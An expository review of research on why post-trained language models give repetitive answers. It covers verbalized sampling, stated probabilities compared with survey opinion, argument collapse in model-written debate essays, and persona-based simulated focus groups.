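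Suppose a base model's answers to the street question split 60/30/10 among broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and present access. With γ at 2, the squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum gives about 78/20/2. With γ at 5, the split is about 97/3/0, and present access appears about once in 8,000 answers.

It is reasonable to assume that all the answers are equally good when they are jokes about coffee, but raters have opinions on contested questions. If they score the case for exemptions higher by 2β, its weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. With γ at 2, the split then becomes 35/64/1, and a different position has the largest share. Such a preference counts as quality in the formula, although it may only reflect who the raters were.

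The power applies to each wording separately, but the example also treats each position as a single answer. Suppose the 60% for broad expansion consists of six wordings at 10% each, while the other two positions have one wording each. With γ at 2, the split becomes 38/56/6. Typicality bias can therefore favour a minority position if people usually express it in the same words.

The estimates of α can't be used directly to calculate γ either, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the ideal balance.

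Typicality bias in preference ratings cannot be the only cause of repetition, because the Olmo 3 experiments showed that models also lose variety when they learn by imitation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose between options in stated proportions. The average distance from those proportions was 0.20 for the base version of Mistral 7B and 0.45 for the post-trained version, which was reportedly trained to imitate examples and not on human preferences.

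### How the method works

Verbalized sampling leaves the model and its sampling settings as they are and changes the request:

1. The prompt asks for a number of answers, usually five, and for the estimated probability of each one "relative to the full distribution".
2. The model writes all the answers and their probabilities in a single reply.
3. If the user needs only one answer, a separate program draws it from the list according to the stated probabilities.

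The stated probabilities often need rescaling before the draw so that they add up to 1. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the probabilities for five coffee jokes add up to 0.62, so a joke with a stated probability of 0.18 would have a 29% chance of being selected.

After the model states the probabilities, a separate program has to make the random draw. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the same distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 when the model made each choice itself and 0.03 when it stated the probabilities and a program made the draws.

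Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant in which the model reasons step by step before it writes the list, and another in which the user asks for more answers in later turns. Another option is to limit the list to unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.1.

The argument for the method assumes that a post-trained model always gives its most typical reply, and compares three kinds of request. Asked for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke every time. Asked for five jokes, it gives the most typical list of five, and picking one at random makes each joke on the list equally likely. Asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives the most typical list of jokes and probabilities, which could reproduce the base model's whole distribution if the list were long enough and the probabilities were correct.

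If asked for one answer to the street question, a model with γ at 5 would argue for broad expansion 97% of the time. Drawing evenly from a list of the three positions would give each a third of the answers. If the model instead listed the positions with probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%, and answers were drawn in those proportions, only 5% of them would have to change to match a public that divides 60/30/10.

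The proof shows what the third kind of request can achieve, but not that real models state accurate probabilities. It also assumes that the model writes the same list every time, in which case a position missing from the list never appears, however often people ask. A plain list can give some options more weight than others if it can contain repeats. Jang and colleagues also asked for lists of 20 example draws, and the proportions in those lists were as accurate as the stated probabilities.

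### Results in writing and factual tests

For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers, in lists of five, to each of 100 requests for poems, stories and jokes. Their diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity of the answers, expressed as a percentage. The table gives averages across models.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Verbalized sampling with reasoning |
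|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times the level for single requests, which is the paper's best-known result. Its advantage over a plain list was much smaller, between 6% and 20%. People who compared pairs of answers also rated the pairs from verbalized sampling as the most different, though for jokes the lead over a plain list was slight (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale). Quality scores from a model judge fell by one to three points from averages between 59 and 84, about the same drop as for plain lists.

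The main experiments used a temperature of 0.7, which itself makes single answers more uniform. But in tests on poems, verbalized sampling also kept a better balance of diversity and quality as the temperature varied from 0.4 to 1.4. The more capable models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones.

The open-ended question tests used 40 requests with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. The researchers collected 100 answers per request, in lists of 20. On average, single requests produced 10% of the correct answers, plain lists 64%, and verbalized sampling 67%. Asking for further lists in the same conversation raised this to 71%. Claude 4 Sonnet named California in 95 of 100 single answers, but in 5 with verbalized sampling. The share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%.

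One experiment did require a draw at each step. Models played people whom someone was trying to persuade to give to charity, and the researchers compared the donations with those of real participants. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, where 0 means identical. The gap was 0.39 with single answers, 0.29 with plain lists and 0.25 when a program drew from five replies according to their stated probabilities. It was smallest (0.20) when the model chose how many replies to list and the program ignored the probabilities. The last two versions differ in more than the draw, but the result gives no sign that using the stated probabilities helped. The average error for individual conversations hardly changed, from 0.65 to 0.63, so the models reproduced the overall spread of donations better but were not much better at predicting what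 each person would give.

The accuracy check used 300 factual questions. The top answer was correct 31% of the time with single requests and 33% with verbalized sampling, so asking for a list did not make the top answer less accurate. But a program that draws from the list will sometimes choose a lower-ranked answer, and the check did not measure how often those are wrong. For a contested question with factual parts, the risk of drawing a wrong answer matters more than the accuracy of the top one.

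In the safety check, six models refused 98.2% of 353 harmful requests when asked directly and 97.5% with verbalized sampling, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Whether the probabilities add anything

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a router, a program that picks the most suitable model for each question. It also compares verbalized sampling with a request to list all the answers the model can think of. Verbalized sampling did no better than this simpler request, so the researchers left it out of the main experiments.

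They scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. The table shows the results for 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended requests.

| Wording of the request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers, in the user's message | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| List all answers, in the system prompt | 24.6% | 16.9% |
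| The same, with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

A system prompt is an instruction given to the model before the user's message. The last row uses the wording that Zhang and colleagues proposed. In the system prompt, this wording beat the plain list by less than one point, but both models did best with a plain list in the user's message. On simpler questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities raised Llama's score slightly but lowered GPT-4o's when the request was in the user's message.

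The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that asking for many answers at once produces far more variety than asking for one answer many times. Stating probabilities added a little more variety in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but nothing consistent in those by Liu, Xu and colleagues. The comparison covered only two models, neither recent, but anyone who only wants more distinct answers can reasonably start by asking for a list without probabilities.

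Liu, Xu and colleagues found that answers became about two-thirds shorter when models listed everything instead of giving one answer, and that quality declined down the list. On a contested question, the views listed last might therefore get the weakest arguments, which a reader could take as a fault of the views themselves.

### Stated probability and prevalence

A plain list cannot show how much support each view has, so probabilities might be more useful for contested questions than for jokes. But the probability of an answer isn't the same as the share of people who agree with it. The model generates the number as text, like the rest of the reply. The number may reflect survey results in the training data, how often people voice a view online, or a tendency to write plausible-looking percentages.

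Zhang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with the training data in only one case, the names of US states. They counted how often each state appeared in a collection of about 900 million web documents. Two models' stated probabilities were much closer to these frequencies than their single answers or plain lists were. This supports Zhang and colleagues' theory, but frequency on the web is a poor measure of public opinion, since a small group can write a great deal.

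Jang and colleagues tested the method on opinion questions. They asked GPT-4o for the probability of each answer to 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US adults, each with a five-point answer scale. With verbalized sampling, the distance from the survey results averaged 0.23, meaning that 23% of the answers would have to change to match the public. A nearly identical prompt, which asked the model to describe the population's answers, gave a distance of 0.22. The usual alternative, in which the model answers once as each of 100 described people, gave 0.46.

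The advantage held on the 25 questions that GPT-4o estimated worst, where the distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people. Three smaller open models showed the same pattern across all 100 questions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also found that stated distributions did better than choosing one option per simulated person, which often left a single dominant answer.

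This is good evidence that models are better at estimating how Americans divide than at simulating the division, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough to rely on. A distance of 0.23 is large enough to reverse a 60/40 majority, and nobody can check the estimates for a population without survey data.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) examined why stated probabilities match public opinion better. Using the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, they compared the probabilities that three open models stated with those that the models computed for the answer tokens. For each model, the stated distributions were closer to public opinion on average across these places. But the two kinds of distribution were about equally good at identifying the most common survey answer. The stated distributions matched better overall because they were more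 spread out.

The stated probabilities were too spread out, with an average entropy between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people's answers. Sampling from them would therefore tend to overrepresent rare views. The token probabilities were far too concentrated, with an average entropy between 0.17 and 0.51.

An overly even distribution can also score well by accident. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked OLMo 3.1 32B for probabilities without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match of all 66 places, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is divided almost evenly on these questions, so any nearly even distribution would match it closely.

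On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated probability also differed from the one the model was most likely to give when it answered as a typical member of the same population. The figure was about the same when the prompt named no population. Some of these differences may be small, since a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change. Still, a developer who switched to verbalized sampling only for more variety would often change the model's most common answer too.

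Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose mixing the two distributions, with just enough weight on the token probabilities to keep the model's usual answer first. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, this raised agreement with the model's usual answer from 72% to 96%, but the average distance from public opinion grew from 0.29 to 0.34. The mixture is useful for describing how a model behaves, but it preserves the error when the model's usual answer differs from the majority view.

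All these opinion tests were multiple-choice, with a fixed set of valid options. With written answers, the model also has to generate the positions, and it may omit one, invent one that nobody holds, or repeat one in different words. None of these studies measured which side written answers took. Researchers have tried a related request on public debates, asking for a set of deliberately varied essays.

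The effect would also depend on what the user sees. A user who reads the whole list gets several views in one reply, which is closer to Overton pluralism, though each view may get only a sentence or two. Readers may also mistake a listed probability such as 0.55 for a poll result or for the chance that the view is correct. If a program instead draws one answer from the list, the user sees a single view, and only the replies to many users together could satisfy distributional pluralism.

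### Asking only for unlikely answers

Zhang and colleagues present the probability limit as a way to adjust diversity. In creative writing, diversity generally rose as they lowered the limit from 1 to 0.001. In the open-ended question tests, GPT-4.1 covered the most correct answers when the limit was near 0.1 and fewer at 0.01. Below 0.01, models often returned nothing.

On a contested question, the limit excludes the most common views by design, much like an instruction to avoid the usual answer. If the stated probabilities match the 60/30/10 split on car-free streets, a limit of 0.2 excludes both widely supported positions. This leaves the 10% view and any others the model adds to fill the list, which may include views that nobody holds or that the evidence has refuted.

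The limit may also fail to exclude the majority position, because the model assigns probabilities to answers rather than positions. For example, it could list five arguments for broad expansion at 0.12 each. Every answer would be under the limit of 0.2, but all five would support the position that 60% of people hold.

Asking for unlikely answers therefore works better for finding views that ordinary answers leave out than for deciding what users should read. A researcher could use it to collect candidate positions, then check survey data or people's own writing to see how many people, if any, hold them.

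## Asking five models for varied essays on public debates

People also use language models to draft whole arguments, and lists of short answers do not show how varied those arguments would be. In 2026, researchers gave five models questions that human writers had already debated in print. Essays by different models converged on the same few arguments, which the researchers call argument collapse. They then tested whether asking for varied essays would prevent it.

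Most of the human essays came from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ran until 2018 and had several invited writers answer the same question. The study used 1,039 essays from 195 of these debates, about five per debate. Another 448 pieces, which were longer, came from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. The questions ranged from federal money for rebuilding coastal properties to whether restaurants should put salt shakers on their tables.

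The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote under three conditions:

- **Plain question.** The prompt gave the question and asked for an essay of about 350 words.
- **Varied set.** The prompt asked for several essays in one reply, about six on average. It told the model to think of the range of responses a group of human writers would produce, and to vary the stance, the central claim and the supporting arguments as much as possible.
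- **Assigned position.** The prompt described one of the human writers by background, tone and central claim, and asked for the essay that this person would write.

All the prompts included an instruction to write as if it were the day the debate appeared, without hindsight. The models could not search the web.

### Matching arguments and counting the unique ones

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, summarized each essay's main argument in one sentence and listed the supporting arguments. It then compared the main arguments on each question in pairs and labeled each pair "equivalent", "strong overlap", "weak overlap" or "different". The researchers counted the first two labels as a match.

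Strong overlap means that two arguments share a core proposal but add different details. In an invented example from the instructions, two essays argue that a town should require people to park electric scooters in marked areas. They match even though one adds fines and the other a map of free spaces. Two essays that argue for less traffic on a main street do not match if one proposes redesigning the street for buses and bicycles and the other proposes raising parking prices. This distinction is finer than stance, since both traffic essays are on the same side.

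Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand to check the method. They agreed with each other 90% of the time on whether there was a match, and Gemini agreed with each of them 93% of the time. Agreement on the exact label was lower, between 63% and 72%.

The main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in it. Larger groups contain more matches, so the researchers calculated the rate that they would expect in random samples of a fixed size:

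U = (1/n) × sum over all arguments i of [ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1) ]

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, and dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each term is the probability that an argument in the sample matches none of the others drawn with it.

An example is a group of 10 arguments in which three match one another and the other seven match nothing. When one of the three is in a sample of 5, the other four arguments in the sample come from the remaining nine, which allows 126 combinations. Of these, 35 avoid both of its matches, so it has a 35/126 chance of being unique, or 0.28. An argument with no matches scores 1. The group's unique rate is therefore (3 × 0.28 + 7) ÷ 10 = 0.78. With all ten in the sample, it would be 0.70.

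The unique rate does not measure how many positions the essays take. It is zero when all five essays make the same argument, but also when three make one argument and two make the opposite one.

### What the request for variety added

In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' when given the plain question. Nearly every argument from one model had a match in another model's essay. Asked what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five models wrote that technology companies' influence modernises public services but threatens democratic accountability, and the one-sentence summary of each essay began with "While".

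The varied sets contained many more distinct arguments. The table gives the share of main arguments that matched no other essay in the same set.

| Writers | Unique main arguments |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek | 62.6% |
| Human writers | 61.9% |
| Claude | 58.5% |
| MiniMax | 53.2% |
| GPT | 45.0% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 3.4%, which describes five essays by five different models, while each model's row in the table describes several essays by one model. The human figure differs slightly from the 65.3% because it uses every writer in a debate rather than samples of equal size. Even so, a single model asked for variety repeated itself about as little as a panel of people did.

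The varied sets did less well at covering the human writers' arguments. Each model reproduced only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments, and the five models together reproduced 73.9%. Gemini's unique rate was almost twice GPT's, but its coverage was only slightly higher.

Most of the arguments the models missed were ones that only one person had made. Of the arguments that several writers shared, 98.1% appeared in at least one model's essays, compared with 67.8% of those with a single author. In the Silicon Valley debate, one writer questioned the case for more visas for skilled foreign workers, but none of the models' essays did. In a debate on overcrowded national parks, one writer proposed higher entrance fees and no model did. Broad, direct answers to the question were the easiest for the models to reproduce.

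### Arguments that no writer had made

Between 40% and 52% of the added arguments matched nothing that the human writers had said. The models converged again on one of these arguments in the Silicon Valley debate, where all five argued that the arrival of technology workers in government was a necessary corrective.

An unmatched argument may still be a good one. Three of the five models argued that restaurants should remove salt shakers so that people eat less sodium. None of the six writers in that debate made this argument, but the models didn't invent the health case for eating less salt. The unmatched share therefore doesn't measure validity, which depends on whether anyone holds or can defend a view.

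About 62% of the writers' main arguments matched no other writer's in the same debate, so failing to match a handful of human essays is a weak reason to doubt a model's argument. Recovering half of the human arguments is also not obviously a poor result, since only about 38% of the writers' arguments had a match among the four or so other members of the panel. The calculations differ in detail, because the models' coverage counts each distinct argument once, but they give no sign that a model's varied set differs more from the writers' arguments than the writers' arguments differ from one another. A second panel of people answering the same questions would have settled this, but the study did not have one.

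The earlier paper *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did compare models with groups of different sizes. Crowd workers wrote as many opinions as they could on statements such as "It's good to be a hard worker". Models generally produced more diverse opinions than one person, but two or more people together produced more than a model.

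The panellists were also selected. Common Sense Media, which reviews websites for parents, described the contributors to Room for Debate as "knowledgeable outsiders". A guest curator helped to assemble the essays for the site's 2013 debate *Do Black Intellectuals Need to Talk About Race?* A critic pointed out in GOOD's *The New York Times' White People Problem* that none of the nine financial experts in a debate on wealth inequality was a person of colour. Editors who want a lively page have reason to choose people who will disagree and to avoid two essays with the same point. Such selection would raise the human unique rate above what the same number of randomly chosen experts would produce.

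Expert panels miss arguments as well. *Project Debater APIs* (2021) describes a television programme for which software summarised thousands of arguments from the audience, including some that had not come up in the experts' debate. The human essays are good evidence that informed people make certain arguments, but they are weak evidence about which other arguments exist and do not show how many people hold any of them.

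### Whether the models had already read the debates

Room for Debate ended years before the developers trained these models, so its essays may well have been in their training data. The researchers therefore looked separately at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, from May 2025 to February 2026. In these forums, 84.0% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' main arguments when they were asked the plain question. The varied sets recovered 53.8% of the human arguments, about the same share as in the older debates.

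Only Gemini allows a clean check, because its training data ended in January 2025, before all six forums. GPT's data ended in December 2025 and Claude's in January 2026, so only one forum clearly came after the cutoff for each. DeepSeek and MiniMax have not published their cutoff dates. Six forums is also a small sample.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the missing arguments. A model that had memorised essays from a debate should be more likely to reproduce the writers' arguments, so exposure to the essays would make coverage look better than it is. Memorisation could explain some of the convergence between models if they had all learned the same few essays on a question.

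Hindsight is harder to rule out, because a model told to write as if it were 2012 still has information about which arguments became common later. Some of its unmatched arguments may come from that information. The researchers removed debates that depended heavily on fast-moving events, but they acknowledge that smaller mismatches remain.

### The shift in stance

The request for variety also changed how often the essays took each side. For 97 debates with two clear sides, a model labelled each essay on a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. Support meant answering yes to the question, or choosing the first option if the question offered two. The share of the models' essays that supported the proposition fell from 56.1% with the plain question to 49.6% in the varied sets, close to the human figure of 49.7%.

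There is some evidence that models tend to support whatever proposition they are given, in which case the shift would look like a correction. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 policy propositions before the 2026 Swedish election. When the wording was neutral, no model wrote mostly against any of the propositions, although these pointed in different political directions. On 50 propositions, at least half of Grok's texts gave only the supporting side. The same was true of ChatGPT for two propositions, and it usually wrote balanced text.

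Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the choice and wording of the propositions may explain the lack of opposition. One of their neutral prompts asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. By contrast, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering short questions in English, German and Polish leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement. Models have therefore not been shown to have a general habit of agreeing, and the direction of their bias may depend on whether they write an essay or pick an answer.

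The match with the human figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a model told to vary its stance can write half of its essays on each side, which gives 50% support on any question. The human writers were also close to 50%, perhaps because editors wanted both sides represented. In National Review's *N.Y. Times Room for Debate*, one contributor counted seven writers in a debate on Israel and the Palestinians, three on one side and four on the other, "more or less".

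An average over many debates can hide large errors in each of them. Suppose five of six writers support one proposition and one of six supports another, so that overall support is 50%. A model that writes three essays for and three against each proposition matches that average, but in each debate a third of its essays would have to take the other side to match the writers.

For the same reason, the fall of 6.5 percentage points may understate the change a reader would notice in any one debate. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked leading models disputed questions in neutral wording and made them choose a side. For 38.6% of model-question pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. If the essay models are similar, the 56.1% support is an average over many debates in which nearly all the essays take one side, and asking for a varied set adds essays on the other side.

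This is an improvement for someone who wants to see the disagreement. It brings the essays closer to Overton pluralism if the person reads the whole set. It does not correct the essays towards public opinion, because the panels were not a sample of the public.

The varied essays were also less likely than the human ones to take a strong position for or against (66.4% compared with 76.1%). Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar pattern when people wrote with a model's help. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Among those who had the model write much of the text, neutral essays were nearly 70% more common. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

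It is unclear how much of the gap in firmness is a fault. Newspapers invite people to write opinion pieces because they have something definite to say, so 76.1% is probably higher than the share among informed people in general. The labels are also rough. In a check on 20 essays, the model's label agreed with a researcher's on 14, and strong support is hard to distinguish from weak support. Still, varied essays that qualify their conclusions more often than committed advocates do will give readers a milder version of the dispute.

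### Supporting arguments

Essays can share a main argument and defend it in different ways. To study this, the researchers selected 16 of the *New York Times* debates in which all five models and at least three writers had made the same main argument. They calculated unique rates for the supporting arguments. The table shows the results for two definitions of a match.

| Essays compared | Unique, if a shared core point counts as a match | Unique, if only equivalent points match |
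|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Five models, varied sets | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| One model, given different writers' positions | 18.4% | 72.7% |
| Five models, plain question | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Five models, given the same writer's position | 6.8% | 56.4% |

The definition of "unique" greatly changes the figures but not their order. Under the looser definition, asking for variety more than doubled the models' unique rate, but it was still little more than half the human rate. In 16 *Boston Review* forums, where the essays are longer, the unique rate under the looser definition was 42.2% for people and 16.3% for models given the plain question.

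Assigning a position helped less than asking for variety. But the writers in these debates had similar main arguments, so the prompts differed mostly in the writer's background and tone. The result shows that such details do little to vary a model's reasons. Positions further apart might have varied them more.

The models' reasons were also more general than the human writers'. A human essay on cyclists called for bicycle lanes physically separated from cars, and one on cybersecurity recommended complex passwords and regular software updates. The models more often cited unnamed research or proposed abstract reforms. The varied sets also kept much of the models' usual form. About 90% of their paragraphs were explicit argument, compared with 72% in the human essays, which included more explanation and background.

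In 26 debates, the researchers found that varied essays taking strong and opposite positions shared 12.7% of their supporting arguments, compared with 6.5% for human opponents. In a debate on pedigree dogs, one model essay condemned modern breeding because judging standards reward looks over health. Another used the same point to argue for keeping the practice but reforming it. This overlap can be useful because it shows that the two sides disagree about what to do, not about the facts. It also means that counting the different stances in a set overstates how many different reasons the set contains.

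### Automated judges prefer common arguments

The researchers also tested whether the programs that developers use to score answers reward rare arguments. They used six: two reward models trained on human preferences, three language models that followed published instructions for judging answers, and one reward model trained on preferences in creative writing.

In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument also appeared in another essay with essays whose main argument was unique. They did this separately for human essays and for the models' varied sets. In both groups, all six evaluators preferred the essays with common arguments, in 59% to 75% of the debates, where 50% would mean no preference. Eleven of the twelve results were statistically significant.

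The researchers also compared human and model essays with equivalent main arguments. Five of the evaluators preferred the model's essay in 89% to 100% of debates, while the creative-writing model had no clear preference. Three evaluators still preferred the models' claims in 78% to 85% of debates when the researchers compared them with paraphrases of the human writers' claims, so polished wording did not fully explain the preference.

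The preference for common arguments resembles the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings, but an argument may be common because it answers the question more directly or has better evidence behind it. The study measured diversity and did not rate the arguments' quality independently of the evaluators, so it can't show whether the evaluators were biased against rare arguments or reasonably judged many of them to be weaker.

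In both cases, a developer who asks a model for twenty varied essays and keeps those a reward model scores highest would tend to discard the rare arguments that asking for variety had added. Preference training on such scores would also make the model produce these arguments less often, although the researchers did not train a model to measure the size of this effect.

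## Personas and simulated group discussions

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a described person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio. A program can repeat a question with a different description each time, and some companies sell simulated interviews and focus groups that work this way. In the essay study, describing a writer's background and tone did little to vary a model's supporting arguments, but the described writers agreed on the main point.

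Simulated focus groups usually combine detailed personas with conversation, which makes it hard to tell which one adds variety. Yao (2026) tested them separately in *More Is Not More*.

### Five levels of detail and three formats

Yao took 100 questions from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Jiang and colleagues also used, and put them to seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions covered subjects such as religion, gender and economic systems. Yao also wrote profiles of 20 fictional Americans and gave them to the models at increasing levels of detail:

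1. None: the model learns only that it is a helpful assistant.
2. Role: one sentence gives an occupation, such as elementary school teacher.
3. Basic: the profile adds a name, age, race, gender and place.
4. Mid: it also gives education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning, in about 60 words.
5. Pro: a life story of about 150 words completes the profile.

Yao crossed these levels with three formats. In single calls, each persona answers once and alone. In self-prompting, the model answers and then receives the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?" twice. In group discussion, five personas speak in turn for three rounds and can read what the others have said. Yao did not instruct them to agree or disagree.

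Replies from a discussion contain courtesies that replies from single calls lack, so comparing whole texts would partly measure format. Yao therefore used another model, DeepSeek V3.2, to extract separate statements from every reply that someone could agree or disagree with. The model left out plain facts, practical advice, hedges and remarks such as "As a teacher". Yao checked 398 of the extracted statements by hand and judged 98.2% correct.

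Yao mainly measured spread as one minus the average cosine similarity of the opinions' embeddings, the score Zhang and colleagues used for creative writing. Yao also clustered similar opinions and counted the clusters, using random samples of equal size so that a format with more replies would have no advantage.

A separate measure of how far two conditions differ is the share of opinion clusters in one that have no close match in the other. Some clusters will lack a match by chance, so Yao set a baseline by randomly splitting in half the answers one model gave without personas. About 30% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other.

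These measures reflect the range of points the models made. They capture little about stance, because a statement and its denial have very similar embeddings. Yao did not record which side the answers took, and some of the questions leave little choice. In one, the models had to give in-depth reasons why capitalism is inefficient and harmful.

### Occupation and demographic detail

The table shows the spread of opinions for single calls.

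| Model | None | Role | Basic | Mid | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Gemini | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Kimi | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.705 |
| Llama | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Grok | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| Qwen | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.695 |

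A sentence naming an occupation produced most of the gain in spread on every model except Llama. Adding a name, age, race, gender and place clearly reduced the spread on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and Kimi, and raised it on DeepSeek and Llama. On GPT-5.4-mini, these details removed nearly all of the gain from the occupation. Adding a life story restored some of the spread, but on two models the full profile still produced less spread than the occupation sentence alone.

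Personas also reduced the average number of opinions per question across six models, from 338 without a persona to 204 with the full profile. But in samples of equal size, the full profile produced 13% to 61% more clusters, so the opinions were more varied.

Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of associations from the training data, while demographic details push the model towards a stereotype. However, in the prompts that Yao prints, "Respond from that perspective" follows the occupation sentence, while the Basic profile has no such instruction. Some of the drop from Role to Basic may therefore come from the missing instruction rather than the added details.

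Occupational personas may also increase the spread of answers partly by changing the examples rather than the opinions. When asked why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, the teacher persona said that classmates call confident girls bossy and confident boys leaders. This example is concrete and useful, but it supports the same explanation as the abstract answers about upbringing that the model gave without a persona. A nurse and a farmer who hold the same opinion but illustrate it from their own work would also increase the spread.

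Political leaning is added to the profile at the Mid level, and on most contested questions it should matter more than anything added earlier. The 20 people included Democrats, Republicans and a libertarian, yet moving from Basic to Mid raised the spread by only 0.004 on average, the smallest step in the experiment. Either political leaning mostly had no effect on the models' answers, or the answers changed sides in ways that the embeddings did not capture.

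In a small blind test by Yao, 27 people compared 42 pairs of replies, each pair containing one reply from a Role prompt and one from the matching Basic prompt. Two people judged each pair. They found the Role reply broader in 38.1% of judgments, the Basic reply broader in 28.6%, and the two about the same in 32.1%. The difference between Role and Basic is not statistically significant, and the two judges of a pair agreed only about half the time. The judges also found Role replies broader than Pro replies more often than the reverse (44.0% against 27.4%), although the Pro profile scored higher on the embedding measure for most models. That difference was not significant either. Each judge saw single replies, so the test did not measure how much 20 personas differ from one another, which is the reason for using them.

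### Higher temperature and requests for diverse perspectives

Yao also tried four simple changes to single calls without personas. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the spread by at most 0.004. Asking the model to "consider diverse perspectives" increased it by 0.001 to 0.015, and mentioning that respondents vary in age, income, politics and so on had a similarly small effect. Rotating through five personality descriptions, such as "analytical" or "skeptical", increased it by 0.007 to 0.040, on average only 37% of the gain from an occupation.

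Asking for diverse perspectives had only a weak effect here, where the model received the request in 20 separate calls and had no record of its other answers. It could follow the instruction every time by giving the same survey of views. Asking for variety greatly increased the number of distinct arguments in the essay study, where the model wrote all its essays in one reply and could make each one differ from those before it. Personas and personality descriptions avoid repetition across separate calls because they change the prompt from call to call.

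### Follow-up questions and discussion

Follow-up questions increased the spread on every model tested, even without personas. On Grok and Llama, asking the model twice what else it thought increased the spread more than assigning it an occupation in single calls. This may be the easiest method for someone who just wants more points to consider.

Group discussion also produced more varied answers than single calls, but it reduced the benefit of having different personas. Going from no persona to the full profile raised the number of clusters in equal samples by 82% with self-prompting, 46% with single calls and only 15% with discussion. On the question about assertive women, the personas in the discussion agreed that boys learn certain ideas about gender, that the media reinforce these ideas, and that meeting more strong women is the solution. When the same personas answered alone, they also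 mentioned insecurity and the sharing of power in a relationship.

Telling the personas to disagree did not increase the spread of their opinions by Yao's measure. In a further test on one DeepSeek model, the spread in the later rounds was 0.723 with the neutral instruction, 0.690 when the personas had to seek agreement, 0.716 when they had to bring out their differences and 0.680 when they had to add new positions. The personas told to disagree produced 120 opinions per question, compared with 72 under the neutral instruction. Yao takes this to mean that rebuttals stay within the frame of the points they rebut. But embeddings place a claim and its rebuttal close together, so this measure is poorly suited to testing an instruction to disagree.

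Yao's central claim about formats is that they produce different opinions. With five full profiles, an average of 79% of the clusters from self-prompting or discussion had no match in the other format, about 50 percentage points above the 30% baseline. Yao advises combining formats instead of choosing one.

The baseline is probably too low. Each self-prompted conversation opens with the same prompt as a single call, so its first answers are a second sample of single-call answers, and the two formats should overlap substantially. Yet with the same five profiles, 76% of the clusters from single calls had no match in the self-prompted conversations. Detailed personas seem to give different answers each time the program runs them, and the samples from five personas are small. These two factors, rather than the format, may explain most of the 79%. Running one format twice with the same personas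 would have given a fairer baseline.

The comparison without personas is better evidence. About 62% of the clusters from self-prompting, and about the same share from discussion, had no match among the single calls, while only 39% of the single-call clusters had no match in the self-prompted conversations. Later turns add opinions that single calls miss, so combining formats will cover more, though it is unclear how much more than running the best format again.

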